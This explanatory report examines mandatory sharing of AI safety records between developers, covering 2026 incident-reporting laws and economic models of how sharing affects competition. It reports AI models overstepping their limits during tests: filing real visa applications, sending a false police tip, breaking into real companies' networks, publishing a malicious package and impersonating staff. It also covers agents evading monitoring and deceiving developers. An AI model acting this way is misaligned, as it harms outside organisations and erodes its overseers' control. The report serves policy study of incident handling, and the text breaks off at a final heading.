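# Mandatory sharing of AI safety records among developers and its effects on competition

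## What AI safety records contain and who receives them now

Companies that build advanced AI models keep records of what has gone wrong with them and of tests of what they can do. Older and larger developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more of these records than newcomers because they have trained more models and watched them in use for longer. Mandatory sharing of AI safety records (mandated sharing, for short) is a legal duty to make such records available to other developers, directly or through an intermediary. The usual argument for it is that a safety failure one company has found and fixed need not happen again at another. But the duty is also a matter of competition policy, because it would transfer knowledge from incumbents (firms already established in the market) to entrants (firms trying to enter the market or catch up with its leaders). The effect on competition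 could go either way. Shared records may spare an entrant a good deal of expensive discovery, but they may also weaken a firm's reason to test or give a few large rivals a clearer view of one another.

As of December 2026, AI laws and bills in the United States and the European Union mostly deal with developers' reports to governments, not sharing among developers. Competitors learn nothing from a report that only a regulator sees. How far the existing requirements fall short of mandated sharing depends on which records they cover and who may read them.

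### Incidents, near misses and evaluations

An incident record is a developer's account of an event in which an AI system caused harm, escaped its limits, or was seriously misused, with its causes and fixes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A useful record of the episode would also include logs of the model's steps, the reason it could reach a live website, and any changes Anthropic made afterwards.

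A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. If a network filter had stopped the same model before it reached the State Department's site, no application would have arrived and nobody outside the company would have noticed, but the test set-up would have had the same weakness. Near misses matter to safety engineers because they are more common than accidents and show which safeguard held.

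An evaluation record contains the methods and results of tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. A developer might have a model try to break into a simulated company network fifty times with its refusals switched off, then record how often it succeeded, what routes and tools it used, and how much computing power it needed. Outsiders usually hear only the success rate, but another developer would need the other details to repeat the test.

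Official definitions differ somewhat from these. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. An attack in which someone else directs the model, for example by hiding instructions in text it reads, does not count as the primary cause of a control incident, though it could well be an incident in the broader sense used here. The guidance also has a separate category for near misses, which are events that created a reasonably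 foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

### Regulators, closed exchanges, developers and the public

The same record affects competition quite differently depending on which of four kinds of recipient gets it.

A regulator can investigate and order changes. It may also see patterns across companies that no single company sees, but rivals learn from it only if it shares information with them.

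In a closed exchange, only members give and receive records. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose information-sharing agreement Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. A proposed US antitrust exemption would affect how freely developers may talk to one another. A company outside a closed exchange may be worse off than if there were no exchange, because its established rivals pool what they know without it.

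Mandated sharing is intended to reach all developers, so any firm building models of the relevant kind can obtain the records, even if it has nothing to offer in return.

Developers already publish some safety material by choice, and rivals can read it along with everyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists several reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on how criminals and state-backed groups had tried to misuse their models. A law that requires publication in effect requires developers to share whatever isn't redacted with their rivals. But a company writing for the public, its customers and possible plaintiffs will tend to leave out the detail that engineers at other companies would want.

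### What the laws and bills require

Most of the US rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only very large training runs reach that figure. Several of the rules also include a revenue or spending test, so the heaviest duties fall on the biggest firms.

| Law or bill | Who must report incidents | Deadline | Who may read the report |
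|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal government and state agencies; exempt from public-records requests |
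| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | An oversight office within the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, by severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, under confidentiality rules |
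| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US bill, as introduced) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if life or limb is at imminent risk | Commerce Department staff with a need to know; state attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 (US bill) | Developers of models above capability thresholds that the Commerce Department would set | 7 days | Commerce Department; other agencies; congressional leaders in some cases |

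California acted first with SB 53, which defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The visa applications hurt nobody, so Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report them under SB 53. The definition excludes almost all near misses, except deception that reveals a serious danger before any damage occurs.

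New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope but a shorter reporting deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the act's fixed 72-hour deadline with those in California and the EU, which vary with the severity of the incident. It also notes that both state laws apply only to model developers, not to other businesses in the AI supply chain. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

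The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and to report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives the details. It calls for the fullest incident record of any of these instruments. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, with the shortest deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure, then an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They keep the documents for at least five years. These records go to the authorities rather than to other developers,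 who could learn a great deal from them.

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It sorts developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it. A "frontier developer" is any firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer has also had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge and could raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

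The bill would require developers in every tier to report critical safety incidents. Its list of these incidents resembles California's, but theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. That might cover episodes like the visa applications, though the definitions don't explain "loss of control" and a developer could dispute this. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. Breaking these rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

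A report can meet the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline and still arrive long after the incident, because the clock starts only when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Hoefer also describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard of it in early October. Whether or not that episode would have met the bill's definition of an incident, the 72 hours would have started only in September. Rivals relying on such reports for early warning would have to allow for the same lag.

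Trahan released a revised outline of the bill on 19 November that changes how it would treat state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The version as introduced would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The revised outline would instead make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep more protective laws. Full legislative text had not appeared by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. She would have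 to reintroduce the bill in any case, because bills lapse when a Congress ends in January.

On the same day in November, three other members of the House published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would mandate safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. PYMNTS, relaying a Reuters story, describes it as an early-warning system with a seven-day deadline. According to a summary by the legislative tracker PRIA, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, reportable incidents include attempts to evade oversight or deceive evaluators, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Because even a failed attempt can be reportable, this bill covers more near misses than SB 53 does.

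Hoefer reports that in October, without waiting for Congress, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) These reports, too, would go to federal officials.

### Whether a competitor ever sees the record

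Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require developers to share their records with each other, and RAISE directs incident reports to the state. The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions don't require sharing between developers either. Illinois' SB 315 appears not to require it, but this is inferred from the law's similarity to SB 53 and RAISE. Whether a regulator may share the reports it holds is a harder question.

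A government agency that receives a safety report may share it with other parts of government. California's Office of Emergency Services can forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and state attorneys general who opt in also receive copies. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with other agencies to stop a threat, while exempting the reports from public disclosure. EU authorities have a general duty to protect trade secrets. None of these provisions gives developers access to one another's reports.

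A competitor could see only a summary of these records. From 2027 the Californian office must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The U.S. House of Representatives bill copies this idea and would have the Under Secretary give Congress and the President similar annual totals from January 2028. Such reports tend to become public. An entrant could learn from them, for example, that thefts of weights were more common than losses of control, but not much about how to prevent either. The bill excludes anything that would compromise a trade secret, a developer's cybersecurity or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are the part of an incident record most useful to another firm. Anonymity is also hard to keep unless the figures are very coarse, because only a handful of developers are above the threshold.

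Evaluation records reach more people than incident records do. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, with information on each catastrophic-risk assessment and its results. Large developers must also commission a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. SB 53 likewise makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. Rivals can read these publications, but the developer chooses the redactions and may black out trade secrets and risk-prevention mechanisms here too. Under the federal bill, it must describe and justify what it removes and send the full version to the Under Secretary. A competitor can therefore expect to learn a test's results but will often have to guess how the tester ran it.

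Developers might also learn from one another's records indirectly, through shared verifiers. The bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It does not set these organisations up to pass information between developers, and developers could bind them to confidentiality. Still, a verifier that has worked inside several companies will know which safeguards fail, and its general methods will presumably improve. An entrant that later hired the same verifier might benefit a little. This is speculation, since the market for verifiers does not yet exist, and most entrants would hire one late, if at all, because only the very largest firms must do so.

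Under the FRONTIER Act, a new developer would have to report its own incidents, and bear the cost of doing so, as soon as it began training a model above 10²⁶ operations. It would not gain a right to see other developers' incident reports. The bill's spending test could also cover young firms that California's revenue test exempts. For example, a start-up that has raised and spent $1 billion and earned $60 million over three years would count as "large" under the federal bill but not under California's law.

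The closest thing to an official forum for exchange is voluntary and still only planned. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants and listed incident information sharing as an area for future work. NIST also plans to set up a "community of interest" to exchange lessons learned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Depending on who may join and what they contribute, the group could develop into something close to sharing among all developers or remain a place to discuss guidance.

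### Why developers kept incidents to themselves

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, April 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels. It explained that few did so because a firm that discloses its failures alone damages its reputation, while competitors learn from them without disclosing their own. Each firm might prefer that everyone share but still have no reason to go first.

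Five years later, that prediction looked about right. When the Future of Life Institute compared companies in 2025, it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Three of them did publish reports on misuse by outsiders, the kind of record that embarrasses a company least because it shows the company catching someone else's wrongdoing.

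Hoefer adds a legal reason for silence. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Moran's bill tries to address this. In PRIA's summary, the bill would prevent material created solely to prepare a report from being used against the developer in civil, criminal or administrative cases, and filing a report would not waive trade-secret or attorney-client protection. A universal duty to report also deals with the problem of going first, because every covered firm has to report. Neither measure addresses the commercial reason for silence, which is that a developer that paid to discover a failure and work out the fix may lose by giving both to a competitor. A law that requires reporting only to a regulator does not make developers take that risk.

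## How shared records change the position of a new developer

A company that has run AI models for years may know which instructions hidden in a web page can take over its agents, or which promising fixes made problems worse. Its informational advantage is the knowledge it gained from operating and testing its models that a new developer would need money or time to acquire. If the expense or delay keeps the new developer out of the market, or well behind the leaders, the advantage is a barrier to entry, an obstacle that protects established companies from competition.

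Mandated sharing would lower the barrier by letting the entrant read what it would otherwise have to discover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says in a 2026 paper on information exchange that uncertainty deters firms from investing money they cannot get back, so better information can bring new firms into a market. It also cautions that uncertainty about rivals is part of what keeps firms competing. A duty to share would also change how firms behave, because incumbents and entrants would both plan for it. Economists have modelled such effects for customer data, failed research and market information. None of the models below concerns AI safety records, so their results need some adapting.

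### Learning from use

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers over many periods. A product's value to a customer is its basic quality plus the improvements the firm has learnt to make from serving earlier customers, up to some limit. In each period, customers choose the better deal, so one firm wins the whole market. Because the data from these customers improve the firm's later products, either firm may be willing to sell below cost to win them.

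In this model, the firm that would create more value over the long run wins, even if it starts with less data. An entrant whose product improves faster, or keeps improving for longer, can afford to lose money at first and later overtake the incumbent.

Customers may still do badly, because the winner only has to match the best offer the loser could make. As the winner learns more, the loser has less chance of catching up and offers smaller discounts, which lets the winner charge more. Giving the incumbent's data to the firm that is behind would therefore seem to help customers.

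Hagiu and Wright then add a rule that may force the incumbent to hand over its data at the end of any period. An entrant that expects free data has less reason to sell at a loss to gather its own. This free-riding puts less pressure on the incumbent to keep its prices low, even before it has shared any data.

A hypothetical example using their formulas shows how this can go either way. Suppose the incumbent has learnt everything there is to learn, which makes its product worth $10 more per customer in each period. The entrant could close that gap by serving the market for one period, and its product is somewhat better in other respects. Firms value a dollar next period at 90 cents today. Without a sharing rule, the entrant wins at once if its other advantages are worth at least $1 per customer in each period, because $1 every period forever is worth $10 today, enough to cover the initial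 loss.

If the law is certain to transfer the data at the end of the first period, the entrant has no reason to take a loss, so it waits. Sharing then helps customers if the entrant's other advantage is worth less than about 91 cents and harms them if it is worth between 91 cents and $10. Above $10, sharing makes no difference, because the entrant wins immediately either way. In the harmful range, customers pay more in the first period and, in most of it, the entrant arrives one period later than it would have without the law. Only customers lose, and total welfare, which includes the firms' profits, never falls in this version of the model.

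For AI safety, the equivalent of selling at a loss would be paying for tests and cautious early releases to find failures. A new developer that expected to receive the incumbents' incident records next year might put off some of that work. How well the model applies here depends on whether customers pay for safety. A business whose files an agent might delete will presumably pay more for a reliable agent, but harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack, may not affect the price. Where it doesn't, the incumbent's records give it a smaller commercial advantage than ordinary customer data would, so it loses less by sharing them.

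The lead may also be smaller than it looks. In *Data-enabled learning*, a later article for policymakers, Hagiu and Wright argue that people often overstate data advantages. Challengers can buy data or make do with better algorithms, and in many applications a firm can learn most of what it needs from a fairly small number of customers. An AI entrant can likewise hire testers and read published research, but these methods work less well for rare failures. If two developers' agents fail equally often per task, the developer that handles a tenth as many tasks will wait about ten times as long, on average, to see a given failure. The entrant's disadvantage is therefore probably greatest for incidents that appear only in long or heavy use, which outside testers are also most likely to miss.

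### Failures that firms keep to themselves

Incumbents also know what doesn't work. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) ask why a firm would hide a failed project from its rivals and what everyone loses as a result. In their model, two firms race along a promising but risky line of research, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The line may also be a dead end, and only a firm that reaches the end finds out. A second project offers a smaller but certain prize. A firm that discovers the dead end switches to the second project without telling its rival, because a rival still working on the first project isn't competing for the second.

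Secrecy wastes effort in two ways. The uninformed firm keeps working on something its rival already knows is hopeless. It may also give up too early on a good line of research because it takes its rival's silence as a bad sign. Only the weaker firm, which makes discoveries more slowly, gives up early.

To estimate the size of the problem, Akcigit and Liu chose figures to resemble the drug industry. The risky line of research has a 17% chance of being good and would pay $1.4 billion, while the safe one would pay $87 million. If neither firm has any news, the weaker one switches to the safe line after 36 months. By their formula, it then puts the risky line's chance of being good at about 6%. Firms in this simulation spend an average of $499 million for each successful risky drug, but would spend $382 million if they shared their failures and coordinated. Without sharing, the weaker firm wastes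 an average of 9.6 months on research its rival knows to be fruitless, and the stronger firm wastes 11.4 months.

The loss hardly depends on how much the second project is worth. Even if that project would earn only $1 after costs, secrecy destroys 12% of the value the two firms could have created together. The loss would disappear if the project were worth nothing, because a firm would then gain nothing by hiding its failure. These figures come from a simple calibration that leaves out patients, for whom a delayed drug could matter much more. They illustrate how a slight commercial motive can lead a firm to withhold very useful information, but they don't measure what drug companies actually lose.

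AI developers have a similar motive. Suppose a developer spends six months on a method for monitoring its agents and finds that the agents learn to evade it. Sharing the evaluation record would save a competitor those six months, so the developer has a reason to keep it private. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, worry about reputation is also likely to hold back voluntary sharing of near misses. Making records anonymous would ease that worry but not weaken the motive Akcigit and Liu describe, because a competitor saves the same six months whether or not it knows whose failure it is reading about.

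The motive is probably weaker in safety than in drug research, though, because two developers can use the same safeguard, whereas only one firm can hold a patent. A serious accident at one developer may also bring distrust and new rules for all of them, so each has some interest in its rivals' safety.

Akcigit and Liu also work out payments that would make disclosure worthwhile. When one firm reports a dead end, the other pays it. A mediator runs the scheme because a firm that has already seen the information has no reason to pay for it. If a second project is worth $10 million after costs, the smallest workable payments are $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one, and they recover about $22 million of lost value. The weaker firm needs more because its report frees a stronger rival to compete with it for the second project.

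New developers would normally be the weaker firms. If every developer had to share its records, an entrant would learn about the incumbents' failures, but the incumbents would also learn about the entrant's, and a large company could act on that information faster. Akcigit and Liu do not present their scheme as a practical design. Among other things, it requires firms to be able to prove that a project has failed.

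### What rivals learn about one another's markets

A safety record can also contain commercial information. A report on misuse might reveal how many people use a product, what a safeguard costs to run, or when the next model is due. Economists have studied for decades whether a firm in an oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers) gains by telling rivals what it knows about demand or costs, assuming each firm still makes its own decisions.

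The answer depends on how firms compete and on what they are unsure about. In price competition, each firm sets a price and serves whoever comes. In quantity competition, each decides how much to produce, and the market determines the price. The unknown may be common to all firms, such as the strength of total demand, or private to each, such as its own costs. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, worked out the common case for two firms. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information transmission*, found that the results reverse when the unknown is each firm's own costs. For products that are substitutes, a firm does best as follows, whatever its rival does:

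| How the firms compete | Unknown demand, common to both | Unknown costs, private to each |
|---|---|---|
| By price | Share | Conceal |
| By quantity | Conceal | Share |

With common demand, if a firm that competes by quantity tells its rival that demand is strong, the rival will produce more, which lowers the price for both. Under price competition, the same news leads the rival to raise its price, and the first firm can then raise its own. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, found that the pattern in the quantity row also holds for larger groups of firms.

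Raith (1996) later built a general model that covers nearly all the earlier ones. It also allows for a deal in which every firm shares in return for everyone else's information. In the version that Currarini and Feri set out in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, such a deal about a common unknown raises profits if

ε/δ < 2/(n + 1)

where n is the number of firms, ε measures how strongly one firm's decisions affect another's profit, and δ measures how quickly a firm's own returns shrink as it expands. Under quantity competition with steady costs, the ratio on the left is 1 if the products are identical and close to 0 if they barely compete. Two firms gain from pooling what they know when the ratio is below two-thirds. Five firms gain only when it is below one-third. Sellers of identical products never gain, so they would resist a duty to share information of this kind.

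Information sharing that benefits firms may not benefit their customers. In Vives's model, more information about demand benefits society when firms compete on quantity but harms it when they compete on price, because they use the information to charge customers closer to the most they would pay. In a survey for *The Pros and Cons* (2006), a volume from Konkurrensverket, the Swedish competition authority, Vives writes that sharing cost data under quantity competition can move production to the more efficient firms. That gain can be much larger than any harm from market power, except in very concentrated markets. The OECD adds that customers sometimes benefit from firms' mistakes, for instance when several firms overestimate demand and produce too much.

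It is hard to say which kind of competition describes AI, because developers can change the price of using a model overnight but decide how much computing capacity to build years ahead. Vives notes the same difficulty with petrol stations, which compete on price from day to day and on capacity over the long run. Frontier AI is also concentrated, which puts it close to his exception.

However, these models probably have little bearing on the technical core of a safety record. They describe firms that adjust prices or output in response to news about the market, whereas an account of how an agent escaped a test environment helps the reader build a better product. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction in competition law, treating future prices, product strategies and customer-specific data as sensitive, and the sharing of incident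 reports as unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. It warns that access to a rival's unreleased AI models could reveal market-sensitive information. A law that kept sales volumes, customers' names and release dates out of the shared records would remove much of the information that could support tacit collusion, in which rivals compete less hard because each can observe and respond to the others' moves.

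In some models of information sharing, a firm receives the others' information whether or not it gives its own. Mandated sharing would treat an entrant with no records yet in this way. In other models, as in a closed exchange, a firm receives information only if it shares its own. Currarini and Feri show that a small group trading information about demand can gain even when an industry-wide deal would be unprofitable. If the firms' errors are related, members learn something about how outsiders will behave without revealing anything to them. The gain grows with the number of firms left outside. Safety information differs from demand forecasts, but the result supports the suspicion that incumbents may prefer a small exchange to a universal one.

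Vives's survey also covers information that others can verify. Firms with good news publish it, and others can infer that the silent firms have worse news, so the facts may emerge without a duty to share them. This inference fails when nobody can tell whether a firm has the information. A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, may be hiding them, or may never have looked. A duty to share what one knows does not cover incidents a developer never looked for, and it may even make developers less willing to look.

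Most of the classic models can't address that problem, because they treat the amount of information each firm holds as fixed. Ganuza and Jansen (2009) let firms choose how much to find out about their costs and conclude that this may change how sharing affects customers. In a model by Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018), sharing leads firms to acquire more information, and customers gain. Firms that share no longer need to consider what rivals will infer from their prices. So a duty to share need not reduce the search for failures, and whether it does depends on why firms search.

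### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An entrant must address 70 types of failure before it can safely sell a model like the leaders'. Without shared records, finding and fixing each one costs $1 million, or $70 million in all. With the incumbents' records, the entrant spends $0.1 million on each, mostly to check whether the failure affects its own model and to adapt the fix, for a total of $7 million and a saving of $63 million. The law also requires it to report its own incidents and evaluations, which costs $5 million. Its net saving is $58 million, or 5.8% of an entry cost of $1 billion.

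| Change to the example | Entrant's net saving | Share of entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $58 million | 5.8% |
| Public sources already cover 50 of the 70 failures at $0.1 million each | $13 million | 1.3% |
| Entry costs $10 billion | $58 million | 0.58% |
| Only 5 of the incumbents' records apply to the entrant's model | −$0.5 million | −0.05% |
| Heavy redaction raises the cost of using each record to $0.95 million | −$1.5 million | −0.15% |

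In the last two cases, the duty to share raises the barrier to entry it is supposed to lower. If all 70 records are relevant, the entrant breaks even when each saves it about $71,000, so even quite poor records can help. But even in the best case, the saving is small compared with the rest of the billion dollars. It is unlikely to enable a firm to enter that otherwise could not, unless missing safety knowledge was what held the firm back. The records might help more by bringing a launch forward several months, an effect the table does not include.

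Suppose an incumbent is deciding whether to spend $1 million looking for a new failure. Finding the failure would avoid $0.8 million of harm to the incumbent's own business and give it a lead over rivals worth another $0.7 million. It expects to come out $0.5 million ahead, so it searches. If it must share the result at once, it loses the lead. The remaining $0.8 million doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't search. If the users of the record pay it $0.3 million, the total rises to $1.1 million and the search is worthwhile again.

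Any payment above $0.2 million would be enough to keep the incumbent searching. It would search even without a payment if liability law made the failure cost it $1.1 million instead of $0.8 million. A delay before sharing could also work, as long as it preserved more than two-sevenths of the lead's value. If the search cost $1.2 million, however, the incumbent would still search without a duty to share but would stop under one, even with the $0.3 million payment.

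The payment makes entry more expensive. If the entrant alone paid $0.3 million for each of the 70 records, its net saving would fall from $58 million to $37 million. If it split the bill equally with two other users, it would still save $51 million. As the only payer, it would lose its whole saving at about $0.83 million per record, which is well above the minimum needed to keep the incumbent searching. Developers needed no payment to produce the records that existed before anyone expected the law, but taking those records for free may make incumbents doubt that they will be paid for later ones. Pesticide and chemical laws contain similar compensation rules.

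Without payment, the entrant may benefit for a while and then lose out as new records stop appearing. Suppose half of the 70 failures were still undiscovered when the duty began and the incumbents stopped looking. The entrant would have 35 records to read and 35 failures to find, at a total cost of $43.5 million including its own reporting. It would still be $26.5 million better off than with no sharing. But because it would have to share its discoveries too, it might decide that some failures were not worth looking for, and nobody would find those until they did harm.

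Each developer would have a reason to keep searching if it could read the others' records only while it contributed new ones. That rule would shut out a newcomer with nothing to contribute, unless the law gave new developers a few years of access before requiring them to contribute.

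## The 2026 test incidents and what rivals could have learned from them

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. All four developers had hired the same contractor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds practice networks and measures how well models can attack them. The rivals therefore had much the same failure within months of one another. The dates when each developer found out help show whether sharing records sooner would have made a difference.

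### What happened and when

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open. Models that reached the internet mostly treated what they found there as part of the exercise.

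| Developer | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (one case) | January | August | 9 September | Its own search, while preparing files for an outside reviewer |
| Anthropic (three cases) | April onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July | Its own review |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | Irregular told it |
| OpenAI | No date given | 29 July | 4 August | Irregular told it |
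| Meta | No date given | Probably late July | 5 August | Irregular told it |

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during an internal test. The disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days later and to stop all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations, although one was hard to reach.

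Irregular then passed the news to its other customers. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July and also told it about related incidents at other developers. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes how Google announced nothing until the Wall Street Journal reported its case in September. Google had known about the case for about seven weeks by then.

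Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents mainly to a company name that its engineers had invented for one exercise without noticing that it matched a real web domain. Because the internet connection was open, a few runs targeted the real company. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so the break-ins were hard to spot among the many attacks that the exercise called for. In the most serious case Anthropic found, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Irregular disabled the exercise, added safeguards and expanded its manual review of runs. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the exercise is built.

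The number of separate failures is less clear. Irregular says that its customers' disclosures all concern one issue, which originated in a single test scenario. Anthropic says its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that several incidents can share a root cause without being a single incident. But Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the common cause changes how to interpret the events, because one badly configured test environment reflects more on how suppliers are managed, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be evidence about AI. Designers of shared records would have to address this, because readers could easily mistake one fault for four if each developer filed an anonymous report without naming the contractor.

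### Would earlier sharing have prevented the later cases?

Sharing every known incident immediately would not have prevented any of the Irregular cases for which the companies have given dates. Those break-ins happened in January, April and May, and nobody had noticed the open connection before 23 July.

Earlier detection might have prevented some of the incidents. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* says the model reached the internet through the same open path as in one of the three later incidents. If Anthropic had found the January run within a few weeks and Irregular had closed that path, that later incident would probably not have happened.

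Anthropic missed the January case even in its July review. It had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* reports that the company found the missing runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Preparing records for an outside reader helped the company find a case it had overlooked, and a duty to share might have the same effect. That would partly offset the worry that such a duty makes developers less willing to look for incidents.

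OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also shows that a rival may need few details about an incident to learn from it. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that was open all along. The two faults needed different fixes, but OpenAI's report still prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Eight days after OpenAI published, Irregular was telling OpenAI about a second set of incidents that neither company had known about.

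The incident that faster sharing could most plausibly have prevented occurred outside Irregular. On 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cyber evaluation with internet access deliberately switched on. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another developer's models. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations two days before this one began, and its Mythos 5 was among the models that misbehaved, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A general warning on 23 July to everyone testing such models might have persuaded AISI to wait or to set clearer limits. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use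 the internet. A narrow warning about Irregular's accidental connection would have been less useful, because AISI had opened its connection on purpose.

AISI later tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. On 1 October it published an account of the changes, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), partly to help others doing similar work. In another incident that month, agents in an evaluation involving a different contractor, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. It is hard to know how much weight to give this case, since its causes may have been quite different from those of the summer incidents.

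### Who would have gained

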